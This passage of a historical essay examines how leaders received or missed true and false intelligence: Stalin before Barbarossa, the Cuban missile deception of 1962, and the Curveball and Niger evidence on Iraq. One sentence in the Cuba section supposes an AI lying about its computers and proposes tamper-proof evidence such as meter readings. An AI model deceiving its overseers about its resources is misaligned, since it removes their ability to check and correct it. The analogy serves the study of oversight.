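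While they argued, Stalin had his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, ask Schulenburg why Germany was dissatisfied. Schulenburg, who had just been overseeing the burning of secret papers, said that Berlin told him nothing. At 10:20 p.m. the two commanders left with a signed directive. It warned of a possible surprise attack on 22 or 23 June and told troops to occupy their firing positions secretly and disperse their aircraft before dawn, but to avoid any provocation. Most front-line units never received it, because German advance parties had already cut their communications.

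The first warning had come almost six months earlier. Soviet spies had found the plan and reported it promptly, so nearly all of the exposure delay was the time Stalin took to believe them. Even the directive doesn't show that he had fully changed his mind, since Anderson notes that he clung to his delusions after the attack had begun.

### Distrust of Britain

Stalin had reasons to suspect the British. Their troops had intervened against the Bolsheviks after the revolution. In a review of *Grand Delusion*, Balkan_Dave (2021) traces Stalin's mistrust to the execution of 26 Soviet commissars, for which Moscow blamed Britain. By the spring of 1941, Britain was losing in Greece and North Africa and would benefit if Hitler attacked someone else.

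The British warned Stalin truthfully about the invasion, but they also misled him about their own intentions. In May 1941 Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, flew to Britain on a peace mission of his own. British officials used the flight to make Stalin fear that Britain might make peace with Germany, hoping this would discourage him from reaching a new agreement with Hitler.

According to Roberts, Stalin thought the British wanted him to mobilise so that Germany would feel forced to attack. He may have had 1914 in mind, when Russian mobilisation led Germany to mobilise and made war very hard to avoid. On this theory, mobilising in response to a false warning could provoke the German attack it predicted.

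But Stalin couldn't tell from Britain's motive whether the warning was true. Churchill would have wanted to send it whether or not Hitler was about to invade, so Stalin could reasonably have given it little weight and looked for better evidence. Instead, he treated it as part of a plot. Steury writes that once Stalin believed in a conspiracy to deceive him, he took the slightest sign of an ulterior motive as evidence that the conspiracy was larger. More warnings could therefore make him more certain that no attack was coming.

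Stalin also rejected his own sources, which distrust of Britain does not explain, and he found a different objection to each. He ridiculed Sorge, called the air force informant a source of disinformation, said his ambassador in Berlin was "not such a smart fellow" and suspected German generals of sending the deserter. Some of these objections could have been right, but it was much less likely that all of them were, especially as Soviet border troops could see the German army for themselves.

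Stalin had also damaged his best means of checking British intentions. Haslam (2000), in *Stalin and the German invasion of Russia 1941*, points out that Stalin had recalled and executed many of his foreign intelligence officers, and that Moscow had no contact with its agents in London throughout 1940.

### Subordinates who told him what he wanted to hear

Murphy follows three intelligence chiefs whose careers show why people withheld bad news from Stalin. Ivan Proskurov, who headed military intelligence in 1939 and 1940, insisted on telling the truth and was shot in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin's views, and did well. Fitin kept reporting German plans up to the invasion and served throughout the war, but fell into disgrace afterwards.

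Many reports combined accurate facts with a comforting conclusion. On 2 June Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police, described German deployments to Stalin in great detail, but concluded that if Germany really wanted war, it was probably because it had made peace with Britain. Ivan Maisky, the Soviet ambassador in London, called an attack unlikely even though the British had shown him information from intercepted German messages. Neither man had to invent anything to please Stalin, who could accept their facts and still see no need to act.

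Fear also discouraged people from arguing with Stalin. Zhukov later recalled that anyone who told him plainly that he was wrong might be taken straight from the building "to have coffee with Beria". According to Kotkin, Zhukov and Timoshenko also presumed that Stalin knew things they did not. Dmitry Pavlov, who commanded the troops around Minsk, assumed the same. On the last evening before the invasion, he told a caller that those at the top knew better, and he stayed at the theatre when he heard that German columns were moving. The commanders trusted Stalin's information, but some of it came from officials who had altered it to suit him.

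This explains why Stalin heard too few strong arguments for preparing, but not why he rejected the ones he heard. Fitin's service did not add a reassuring conclusion to its report from Berlin. Timoshenko contradicted Stalin about the deserter and survived. Steury, following Murphy, concludes that the intelligence services served Stalin well and that he alone was responsible for ignoring them. This judgment is a little generous to Golikov, but the most important facts did reach Stalin.

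### Missed dates and conflicting reports

By 21 June, 14 dates that intelligence reports had given for the German attack had passed without one, and the only remaining predictions were for the next few days. Stalin also knew that the Germans would soon have too little time for a campaign before winter, so each week without an attack made him more hopeful that they would not invade that year.

The missed dates gave Stalin good reason to doubt the next predicted date, but little reason to doubt that Germany would invade. Some of the dates may have been right when agents reported them, because Hitler had originally wanted his army ready by 15 May and then postponed the attack. The German divisions stayed at the border after each date passed, and more joined them.

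The reports also disagreed about what those divisions were for. Kotkin writes that almost everything on Stalin's desk was hearsay rather than stolen documents, and that his best intelligence predicted both a war and an ultimatum. If Hitler issued an ultimatum, he might not need to attack. In *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, the historian Kirill Anderson adds that Soviet agencies sometimes contradicted each other. Stalin had nothing like the aerial photographs that convinced President Kennedy in 1962 that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba.

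Soviet military intelligence added to the confusion by misjudging how German forces were distributed. It estimated that 120 to 122 German divisions faced the Soviet Union and 122 to 126 faced Britain, with the rest in reserve. According to Kotkin, about 200 divisions were in the east, though that figure may include Germany's allies. This apparently even split made it look plausible that Hitler had not yet chosen between fighting Britain and fighting the Soviet Union.

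Stalin was therefore right that his intelligence contained disinformation. His mistake, as Kotkin describes it, was to call whatever he chose not to believe disinformation. He could have looked for evidence that would distinguish a threat from an invasion. A country that threatens war to win concessions has to say what it wants. Stalin was still waiting for an ultimatum on 21 June, even though Germany had made no demands and had refused to receive Molotov in Berlin, and its diplomats were burning their papers.

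### German deception or Stalin's own reasoning

Historians disagree about whether the Germans deceived Stalin or he deceived himself. In *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973), Barton Whaley gives most of the credit to the Germans. According to a review of the book, he argues that Hitler achieved surprise through a deliberate campaign that hid his intentions. Murphy, who had access to Soviet documents that Whaley lacked, accepts that the campaign encouraged Stalin's mistake but blames Stalin for ignoring excellent intelligence.

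Gorodetsky considers Stalin's reasoning more defensible than Murphy does. In the roundtable, he argues that Stalin thought Hitler was a calculating statesman like himself, and so expected him to bargain. British pressure and ambiguous reports strengthened this belief. Haslam objects that a man who killed much of his officer corps while Germany was rearming was hardly rational and level-headed. He also thinks Gorodetsky underestimates ideology, since Stalin distrusted all capitalist states and saw little difference between democratic and fascist ones.

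*Double Deception*, by James Barros and Richard Gregor, takes a position between these, according to PaperBackSwap's description. It argues that Stalin's wish to avoid war made Hitler's deception credible. This seems closest to the evidence. Stalin already believed that fighting on two fronts was foolish and that Britain wanted him in the war, so the Germans needed only a story that fit both beliefs and explained the troops. The ultimatum did this very well.

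The British saw much of the same evidence without having Stalin to fear. Gorodetsky writes that until the end of May, British intelligence also thought the German deployment was meant to put pressure on Moscow before negotiations. We therefore don't need Stalin's personality to explain his mistake up to then. But the British changed their minds in time to warn him again in June, and he did not change his. German deception can account for much of his error in the spring, but his behaviour in the last three weeks before the invasion owes more to his own suspicions and to the fear he had created around him.

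Stalin might have kept his troops back even if he had thought an invasion fairly likely. As Roberts explains, he believed that war in 1941 could come only from an accident or a provocation, and he saw mobilisation as the most dangerous provocation of all. He also believed that Hitler was restraining aggressive generals. In 1939 German units had crossed the agreed line in Poland, and Hitler had ordered them back when Stalin protested. Keeping Soviet troops out of their positions was a sensible precaution if the generals were looking for an excuse to attack, but disastrous if Hitler had already decided to invade.

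Gorodetsky concludes that even with hindsight, it is hard to find a policy Stalin could safely have followed. Anderson disagrees, noting that Stalin worsened relations with Britain by insisting that it recognise his annexation of the Baltic states. Kotkin thinks Stalin could have weakened Hitler's case for war by publicly offering concessions or pulling troops back from the border. Camouflaging aircraft and airfields would have been even easier, and much less provocative than mobilising, but the Presidential Library list includes a government resolution on camouflage dated 20 June, only two days before the attack.

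Stalin could not have stopped the Germans just by believing the warnings earlier. Roberts blames the Soviet high command as well as Stalin, because it had placed most of the army near the border for an offensive and assumed it would have several weeks to mobilise after fighting began. An alert in early June would probably have saved many aircraft and soldiers, but the army would still have been badly positioned and following the wrong plan.

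## The Cuban missile deception of 1962: independent evidence that arrived in time

In the spring of 1962 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, whose communist government had defeated an American-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs a year earlier. The first to arrive were medium-range SS-4s, which could reach Washington and New York. Khrushchev planned to reveal the agreement with Cuba when he visited the island in November, after the missiles were in place. Until then he had to mislead President John F. Kennedy and the few advisers who would help Kennedy decide how to respond.

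*Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hansen, 2002) describes how the Soviets kept the missile deployment secret. Five officers of the General Staff began the planning. They wrote the plan by hand and sent no messages about it, even in code. The Soviets named the operation Anadyr, after a river in the Soviet far north, and gave many of the troops skis and felt boots. Ship captains learned their destination from sealed envelopes opened in the Atlantic. In Cuba the missiles travelled at night, and their Soviet escorts wore Cuban uniforms and gave orders only in Spanish.

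About 42,000 Soviet troops went to Cuba, and people were bound to notice them. According to a former Cuban intelligence officer whom Hansen cites, the planners responded by leaking accurate information to exile groups in Miami that the CIA thought unreliable. The Cubans also intercepted some 17,000 letters to America that mentioned the troops or missiles, then let them through in late September, expecting the CIA to ignore them. This account comes from one man, but if it is right, the Soviets and Cubans made true reports less believable by passing them through sources they expected the CIA to dismiss.

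### What the Soviets told Kennedy

On 4 September the White House warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviets put offensive missiles in Cuba, as Commentary's *The Missiles of October* recounts. The same day Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, told Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the President's brother, that Khrushchev had instructed him to promise there would be none. Dobrynin gave similar assurances to one of the President's closest aides on 6 September and to the American ambassador to the United Nations on 7 September. On 11 September the Soviet news agency TASS announced that the Soviet Union neither needed nor intended to put offensive nuclear weapons in Cuba.

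Khrushchev also had a private channel through Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer in Washington who met Robert Kennedy more than a dozen times. In July Bolshakov asked the Americans to stop flying over Soviet ships in international waters, for the sake of better relations. According to Hansen, he brought a personal message on 17 October that "under no circumstances" would surface-to-surface missiles go to Cuba. The next day the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told President Kennedy in person that Soviet aid was purely defensive, but by then Kennedy knew about the missiles.

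These assurances all came from Khrushchev, and Kennedy presumably knew that an ambassador says what his government tells him to. They were believable mainly because American analysts had independently reached the same conclusion.

### The estimate and McCone's dissent

The intelligence agencies set out that conclusion, without dissent, on 19 September in CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). They judged that the Soviets were mainly trying to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They thought medium-range missiles in Cuba would be useful to the Soviets but "incompatible with Soviet practice to date", and that even a submarine base was more likely.

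Sherman Kent, who chaired the board responsible for the estimate, defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). Without direct evidence, his analysts had relied on how the Soviets usually behaved, which was cautiously. They had also assumed that Khrushchev understood how angrily Americans would react. Kent pointed out that the Americans did react that way and Khrushchev did back down, so it was Khrushchev who had misread the American mood. This is true, but the analysts' job was to predict what Khrushchev would do, including any mistakes. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, replies that knowing about such mental traps was not enough to protect Kent's analysts from them.

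Other evidence suggested that Khrushchev had become less cautious. A month after the discovery, CIA officer Richard Lehman reviewed the agency's performance for its director. In *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, Lehman (1962) notes that the arms were arriving much faster than in earlier Soviet aid programmes, and that Soviet crews were probably operating them. In August, Soviet crews had also taken submarines on war patrols for Indonesia during its dispute with the Dutch.

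John McCone, the director of the CIA, was the one senior official who expected missiles. He raised the possibility on 10 August and discussed it with the President later that month. He argued that the Soviets were behind in nuclear missiles and would try to catch up. But he was a conservative Republican in a Democratic administration. Holland (2005), in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, adds that McCone also proposed faking an attack on the American base at Guantánamo as a pretext for overthrowing Castro. His politics and this proposal made it easy to dismiss his warning as the view of a man who wanted a war.

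On 29 August a U-2, an American high-altitude spy plane, photographed Soviet anti-aircraft missiles in western Cuba. McCone reportedly said that the Soviets were not installing them "to protect the cane cutters". He cabled from his honeymoon on the French Riviera on 7 September to ask for frequent reconnaissance flights. Three days later he suggested that the missiles might be there to keep American planes away while the Soviets installed more dangerous weapons.

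McCone was right about what was coming but apparently wrong about why the anti-aircraft missiles were there. A Soviet general later explained that they were meant to defend the other missiles against bombing, and that local commanders could not switch on the full system until late October. Kent's analysts therefore had fair reasons to doubt McCone's theory, but much weaker reasons to ignore his request for more photographs. Kent warned that officials stop listening to an analyst who always predicts the worst, but the photographs would have been useful whether or not McCone was right.

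### Six weeks without a photograph of western Cuba

On 10 September the administration restricted U-2 flights over Cuba. A U-2 had strayed over Soviet territory on 30 August, and China had just shot down another. Secretary of State Dean Rusk feared that losing one over Cuba would bring condemnation abroad and demands at home for an invasion. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, asked whether anyone planning the flights "might want to provoke an incident". Since the Bay of Pigs, he and Rusk had suspected the CIA and the military of trying to push Kennedy into war.

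They replaced the CIA's planned long flights across the island with four short ones. Two stayed over international waters, and two crossed only small areas away from the known anti-aircraft sites. The CIA flew only when it expected less than 25% cloud cover, and the weather was bad on 20 of the next 26 days. The last of the four flights was on 7 October. None went near the SS-4 sites around San Cristóbal, in the west.

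The Soviets had wanted less reconnaissance, but American fears did more to cause the gap than anything the Soviets did. The gap also made aerial photographs, normally a reliable source, misleading. To McCone's dismay, officials cited the new photographs to answer critics who said there were missiles in Cuba. On 17 September Rusk told senators that the government had "very firm information indeed" about missile sites, a week after he had helped to restrict the flights that supplied that information.

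### Reports from the ground

Meanwhile, Cubans were seeing the missiles. On 12 September, one man in Havana watched a convoy carrying long objects under canvas, which he later identified as resembling SS-4s. The CIA circulated his report on 21 September. On 17 September, another observer saw a convoy heading towards San Cristóbal, and his report arrived ten days later. A CIA agent in Cuba also described, in secret ink, "very secret and important work" in the same area.

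CIA analysts had good reason to doubt reports of missiles in Cuba. Their files held 211 pre-1962 reports of missile activity there, all of them false or mistaken. Some informants had even described Mongolian soldiers. Analysts had repeatedly used aerial photographs to disprove such reports. In the autumn of 1962 there were missiles in Cuba, but most were anti-aircraft missiles, which an untrained observer could easily confuse with larger ballistic missiles.

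Even so, the analysts noticed that the two convoy reports matched. Between 1 and 3 October they marked an area around San Cristóbal as a suspected SS-4 site and asked for photographs. Kennedy did not hear of the suspected site for about another week. The CIA had told its analysts not to publish reports of missile bases until photographs confirmed them. A second order, meant to prevent leaks, barred any mention of offensive weapons in the regular intelligence publications. Few analysts were cleared to know about U-2 operations, so they waited for photographs without knowing that no flight over western Cuba was scheduled. According to a CIA draft on the affair, the ban had prolonged scepticism "until the eleventh hour".

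Kenneth Keating, a Republican senator, made similar claims in public. War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba* reports that on 31 August he spoke of possible rocket installations, and on 10 October of six missile bases. He refused to give McCone details, and much of the cabinet dismissed the claims as partisan. Stalin had likewise rejected true warnings because he distrusted the people who sent them.

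### The flight of 14 October

McCone returned to Washington in late September. On 4 October he showed the attorney general's committee on Cuba a map of how much of the island nobody had photographed for a month. He told its members that the CIA could not say whether the Soviets were building an offensive force. Five days later the committee recommended one quick flight over western Cuba, and Kennedy approved it. An air force colonel had estimated the chance of losing a U-2 over Cuba at one in six.

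Refugees' reports, which nobody fully believed, probably helped determine where the plane flew. Lehman writes that the first recommendation on 9 October was to photograph the suspected missile site. McCone denied in December that the flight went there because anyone suspected missiles. Holland explains that McCone wanted to lift the restrictions as a matter of principle, without depending on any single report. Lehman's version fits the documents better, since planners used the analysts' request to search San Cristóbal when they planned the route.

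Bad weather delayed the flight until 14 October, when Major Richard Heyser took 928 photographs in six minutes. The next afternoon, analysts in Washington identified medium-range missiles. A senior CIA official telephoned Bundy that night. On the morning of 16 October the CIA briefed Kennedy, who lifted the restrictions on U-2 flights the same day.

### Why Kennedy believed the photographs

Khrushchev controlled what Dobrynin and Bolshakov said, and his Cuban allies could close ports and intercept letters, but he had no control over the U-2 or the people who examined its film. This protection was partly luck, because the Soviets could have tried harder to hide the sites from above. According to Hansen, they began covering the missiles with nets and tarpaulins only after Kennedy had announced the discovery. Camouflage would not have hidden everything, because each site also had concrete slabs,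 fuel trucks and hundreds of metres of thick cable.

The evidence was also physical, and the analysts could check it against other sources. They had photographs of the same type of missile on parade in Red Square, which the National Security Archive in Washington has published. The CIA also used secret documents from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, to assess the missiles. Khrushchev could still have claimed that the SS-4s were there to defend Cuba, but he had promised not to send them at all. After 16 October, every new assurance gave Kennedy more evidence that the Soviets were lying.

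The photographs reached Kennedy two days after the flight, without going through the publications that had held up the earlier reports. He kept the discovery secret until 22 October, so he and his advisers had nearly a week to debate how to respond. According to Holland's sources, that time helped him choose a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, over an immediate attack. The time would have been much less useful if his advisers had still been arguing about whether the missiles existed.

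Kennedy received assurances, reports and photographs, but only the U-2 photographs, which were physical evidence from a source outside Soviet control, settled whether there were missiles in Cuba. Someone who suspected an AI of lying about its computers would want similar evidence, such as power readings from a meter the AI could not alter. But such a source can also fail. Officials trusted the U-2 because its photographs had refuted false reports, and they relied on it for six weeks while it photographed the wrong places.

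### How close the discovery came to being late

| Date in 1962 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 September | The first SS-4s reach Cuba |
| 17 September | Missile equipment probably reaches San Cristóbal |
| 14 October | A U-2 photographs the site |
| 16 October | The CIA briefs Kennedy |
| 20 October | The CIA estimates that the San Cristóbal site could be fully ready |
| 22 October | Kennedy announces the discovery |
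| 27 October | By the Soviet commander's account, all 24 launchers are ready |
| 28 October | Khrushchev agrees to remove the missiles |

Kennedy learned of the missiles 38 days after the first ones arrived, and 11 days before the Soviet commander, General Igor Statsenko, considered them all ready. In his report, published in English by the National Security Archive (2013), Statsenko wrote that his division was ready ahead of schedule, so the planned date was presumably later. Hansen, citing another Soviet general, says that in late October only about half of the 36 SS-4s were ready for fuelling, which took 18 hours, and that none had been programmed for flight. Statsenko had a reason to make his division look good, and the two generals may have meant different things by "ready". The estimate that mattered in Washington was the CIA's, which left Kennedy only four days before some of the missiles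 might be usable.

Holland argues that a delay of another week to ten days could have changed the crisis, because the first sighting would have come with a warning that some missiles could already be launched. Kennedy would have found it harder to remain restrained and might have had to accept worse terms. Raymond Garthoff, another historian, thinks the gap in the flights hardly mattered, because finding the missiles a week or two earlier would have changed nothing. Both could be right, since Garthoff considers an earlier discovery and Holland a later one. Holland's question seems more useful for judging how safe Kennedy was from the deception.

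His point about worse terms is less convincing. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Holland thinks a later discovery might have forced Kennedy to make the Turkish trade openly, but notes that Kennedy was prepared to do that anyway if other talks failed. The greater danger was probably that Kennedy's advisers would have pressed harder for an attack, or decided too quickly. There was also still some time to decide after Statsenko's launchers were ready, since Khrushchev gave way the next day.

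Historians also disagree about how badly the system had failed. Bundy later wrote that the decision to look harder came in time, though it would have come sooner if officials had listened to McCone. A presidential advisory board was harsher in February 1963, calling the deployment a "near-total intelligence surprise". Officials had also tried to hide the gap in the flights. On 22 October 1962, Robert Kennedy suggested that flights could not have shown the missiles before the last ten days or two weeks, but Lehman's review found that a camera might have photographed them as early as 17 September.

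The decision of 10 September may not have caused the whole delay. Holland blames it for most of the month that passed between 17 September and the discovery. But Lehman writes that the long flights the CIA proposed on 10 September were for the parts of Cuba that the previous two flights had missed. San Cristóbal was not among them, because the U-2 had photographed the area on 29 August, before there was anything to see. Without the restrictions, the CIA might have finished those flights sooner and photographed western Cuba again in late September, if the weather had allowed. The restrictions may therefore have delayed the discovery by about two weeks rather than four.

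### What the Americans never found

The photographs showed the missiles but not their nuclear warheads, the first of which had reached Cuba on 4 October. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Photographs That Prevented World War III*, Kennedy repeatedly asked where the warheads were, and the CIA could not give him a definite answer. Its analysts eventually suspected a guarded facility near the port of Mariel, but they were wrong. They also estimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba at about a quarter of the true figure.

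The most dangerous mistake was failing to recognise the Soviets' tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons for use against an invading army or fleet. The Soviets had 98 tactical warheads in Cuba: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets and six bombs for aircraft. American analysts saw a Luna launcher in photographs on 25 October but discounted the possibility that its nuclear warheads were on the island. They mistook the nuclear cruise missiles for conventional coastal-defence missiles.

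In both cases the Americans photographed the weapon and misjudged what it carried. Kennedy's advisers were considering an invasion. Soviet commanders were physically able to fire the tactical weapons, and on 27 October Moscow was worried enough about this to forbid them to do so without direct orders. The National Security Archive concludes that the commanders would very probably have used the weapons if American troops had landed. The photographs helped Kennedy avoid a war partly by giving him time to choose a blockade, but an invasion based on the same photographs could have led his troops into a nuclear attack.

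The Americans did not discover these weapons after the crisis either. Khrushchev at first intended to leave them in Cuba. His deputy Anastas Mikoyan told Castro on 13 November that even inspectors on the ground would find it practically impossible to locate the warheads. Mikoyan then decided that Castro was too unpredictable an ally to be given them. Castro asked to keep the weapons, pointing out that the Americans didn't know about them and that he could hide them in caves. The Soviets shipped them home on 1 December, and the Americans did not learn until 1992 that they had been there.

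## Iraq, 2002–2003: false evidence exposed in public before the war began

After the Gulf War of 1991, American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than they had thought. United Nations inspectors left Iraq in 1998, and for the next four years the agencies had little reliable information about the country. In October 2002 they nevertheless concluded in a formal estimate for President George W. Bush's government and Congress that Iraq had biological weapons, probably had chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March 2003, searched the country and found that all three claims were wrong.

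Bush and a few advisers decided to invade Iraq. Their speeches before the invasion included two false stories about Iraqi weapons. One came from an informant codenamed Curveball, who described mobile laboratories for making germ weapons. The other came from forged documents about uranium from Niger. The WMD Commission, which Bush had appointed and which is usually called Silberman–Robb after its chairmen, traced both stories in its 2005 *Case Study* of Iraq.

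### Curveball

In *The Record on Curveball*, Prados (2007) follows CBS News in naming the informant as Rafid Ahmed Alwan. Alwan arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. He told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that he was a chemical engineer and had worked on a secret project to put germ laboratories on trailers to hide them from inspectors.

The BND passed its notes to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which circulated almost 100 reports from Alwan between January 2000 and September 2001. Analysts at the CIA's weapons centre relied on these reports for the October estimate, and the claim went from there into speeches. Alwan spoke in English and Arabic, the Germans wrote down his words in German, and the DIA translated the German into English. The Germans refused to let the Americans question him, giving as one reason that he spoke no English.

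Nobody along this route took responsibility for checking whether he was honest. DIA officers saw themselves as a "conduit" and left that to the analysts. The analysts could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically possible, and they thought it was.

There were early reasons to doubt Curveball, the Iraqi defector. In May 2000 a Defense Department officer, the only American to meet him before the war, noticed that he spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover. In 2001 two foreign intelligence services pointed out that photographs showed a wall across the path he said the trailers used. CIA analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to fool satellites. In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service said it believed much of his story, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

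The analysts also thought that three other informants had confirmed the laboratories. Each had supplied a single report, and one was a known liar. The DIA had warned about him in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, so analysts began using it again in July. The October estimate attributed its claims about the laboratories to multiple sources, and its readers could not tell that nearly all the evidence came from one man, the main informant.

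The most serious warning came that autumn, when Tyler Drumheller, head of the CIA's European division, had lunch with a BND representative. According to Drumheller, the German said Curveball had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, but that the BND would deny this publicly to avoid embarrassment. George Tenet, the CIA's director, later wrote that the German remembered saying only that nobody could verify the story.

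On 19 December an assistant to Tenet's deputy, John McLaughlin, held a meeting to settle the matter. Margaret Henoch, who worked for Drumheller, argued that nobody had vetted Curveball, that his story had improved suspiciously over time, and that he had become less helpful once he had permission to stay in Germany. An analyst from the weapons centre replied that his information was detailed, technically accurate and confirmed by another source. The assistant trusted the analyst, who knew the case best, and wrote a memo that played down Henoch's doubts. According to the memo, American contractors had reproduced Curveball's design and shown that it worked. Aftergood (2006) reports in *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* that an arms control expert later found that the contractors had apparently produced only drawings.

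The witnesses disagree about what happened next. Drumheller says he told McLaughlin in January that Curveball was probably a fabricator, and that McLaughlin answered, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." McLaughlin does not remember such a meeting, but remembers asking the weapons analyst about Curveball and receiving strong assurances. Drumheller also says he warned Tenet by telephone the night before Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the UN Security Council. Tenet agrees that they spoke but disputes that they discussed Curveball.

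The WMD Commission was confident that the doubts reached McLaughlin in some form, but was less sure that he heard them in full. It noted that the criticism became milder when people put it in writing and as it moved up the CIA. The Commission found no evidence that anyone passed the criticism on to Powell.

Powell and his staff spent several days at CIA headquarters removing claims that looked weak from his speech. But the CIA had endorsed Curveball's story, and the officials who helped check it either believed him or did not mention the doubts. On 5 February 2003 Powell told the Security Council about an Iraqi's "eye-witness account" of the laboratories, which he said other sources had corroborated.

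The CIA later suspected that Curveball had lied to get permanent asylum, and found no evidence that Iraqi exiles had prompted him to lie.

### The Niger documents

The claim that Niger had agreed to sell uranium to Iraq reached Washington in three reports from a foreign intelligence service. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium* dates the first to 15 October 2001. According to the reports, the agreement was for 500 tons of yellowcake, a uranium concentrate that can be processed further for use in weapons. One report contained the purported exact text of the agreement.

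Vice President Dick Cheney asked for more information, and in February 2002 the CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger. A former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no such contract, but he also recalled meeting an Iraqi delegation in 1999 that he thought wanted to discuss uranium. Most analysts considered this account slight support for the story. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought the account supported its view that Niger was unlikely to make such a sale.

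A foreign consortium controlled Niger's uranium industry, which would have made a secret sale difficult. The bureau dissented in the October estimate, calling the claims "highly dubious", according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. But because of an editing mistake, the dissent appeared about 60 pages from the passage on uranium, in a section on aluminium tubes.

One doubt did reach the White House that month. The CIA asked the White House to remove a sentence about African uranium from a speech Bush was about to give in Cincinnati, and Tenet called the deputy national security adviser to make sure it was removed. The White House took the sentence out.

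On 9 October, two days after the speech, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome copies of the documents behind the story. An analyst in the State Department's bureau soon became suspicious because a companion document with the same stamp described a joint military campaign by several countries, including Iraq and Iran, which had spent most of the 1980s at war with each other. On 13 January 2003, the analyst told colleagues in other agencies that the uranium agreement was probably a hoax.

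The CIA's nuclear analysts had not yet looked at the documents. A copy was in one of the agency's vaults, but the analysts hadn't asked for it because they thought they already had the text. They received copies on 16 January and noticed some inconsistencies but did not realise the documents were forged. The next day the weapons centre told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that attempts to buy African uranium were another sign of a nuclear programme, without mentioning any doubts about the documents.

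In his State of the Union address on 28 January, Bush said that the British government had learned that Iraq had recently tried to buy uranium from Africa. His staff cited the British government because it had already published the claim. Nobody in the intelligence agencies asked them to remove it. Tenet had received a draft the day before the speech and handed it to an assistant, and he later testified that he never read it.

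In October the CIA had gotten a sentence removed from one speech, but it had not withdrawn the reports that the sentence was based on. Three months later, different people could put the claim in another speech without breaking any rule. The State Department analyst's stronger objection, that the documents were forged, reached only other analysts. Powell left uranium out of his speech a week after the second one, after his staff asked the CIA for new evidence and learned there was none.

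### Six weeks from Powell's speech to the invasion

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 October 2002 | The Niger documents reach the American embassy in Rome |
| 28 January 2003 | Bush mentions African uranium and mobile laboratories |
| 4 February | The United States gives the documents to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| 5 February | Powell describes the laboratories to the Security Council |
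| 3 March | The IAEA tells American diplomats that the documents are forgeries |
| 7 March | The IAEA says so in public |
| 11 March | The CIA accepts the finding |
| 16 March | The United States advises the inspectors to leave Baghdad |
| 20 March | The invasion begins |
| May 2004 | The CIA withdraws Curveball's reports |

UN inspectors had returned to Iraq, with the IAEA responsible for nuclear inspections. The IAEA had asked for evidence about Niger in early January. Once it had the documents, it compared their format, contents and signatures with letters from Niger's government, according to the American broadcaster VOA. The forgeries were crude. CNN (2003) reported a "childlike" version of the president's signature, and a letter dated October 2000 that carried the name of a man who had last been foreign minister 14 years earlier. Another document listed 7 July 2000 as a Wednesday, but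 it was a Friday.

Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council on 7 March that the documents were "not authentic" and the allegations based on them unfounded, according to Dawn's *ElBaradei debunks proof against Iraq as fake*. The Irish Times' *US, British claims relied on fake documents, ElBaradei tells UN* adds that he cast doubt on the rest of the public evidence for a revived nuclear programme. The next day, Warrick (2003) reported in the *Washington Post*, in *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake*, that ElBaradei had also rejected a nuclear claim Bush had made in two major speeches. ElBaradei was still willing to examine new evidence about uranium from Africa, according to VOA. In February, UN News' *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity* had reported that he planned to bring in more inspectors and hold more private interviews with Iraqis.

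The finding reached the top of the government at once, when on 8 March the DIA sent the Secretary of Defense a memo about the *Post* article. The DIA argued that the IAEA was relying too much on one set of documents and that the United States had other evidence. This included a report of uranium in a warehouse in Benin, but an American officer had looked there in December and seen what appeared to be bales of cotton. On 11 March, the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) stated that the CIA did not dispute ElBaradei's conclusion. The CIA did not say whether it still thought Iraq had sought uranium in Africa.

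The forgery was therefore exposed while leaders could still decide against war. It took about five months to find after the documents reached Rome, mostly because American agencies were slow to examine them. Telling the leaders took a day or two, and the CIA accepted the finding within four days, which left nine days to act on it. Instead, the American government advised ElBaradei to pull his inspectors out, according to an IAEA press release of 17 March.

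Curveball's story had no such public test before the war. In the summer of 2003, investigators in Iraq interviewed the supposed designers of his laboratories, none of whom had heard of him. Travel records showed he had been abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have seen an accident kill 12 of his colleagues. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. The agency withdrew his reports that May. Analysts who had argued for admitting the mistake sooner were forced out of their jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*.

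### The case that bad intelligence misled the leaders

The WMD Commission blamed the intelligence agencies. It questioned the analysts who had worked on Iraqi weapons, and all of them said that political pressure had not changed their judgements. Many said they did not see how they could have reached any other conclusion from the evidence they had. Other countries' intelligence services also believed Iraq had weapons, although the commission thought this agreement came partly from services sharing reports without revealing their sources.

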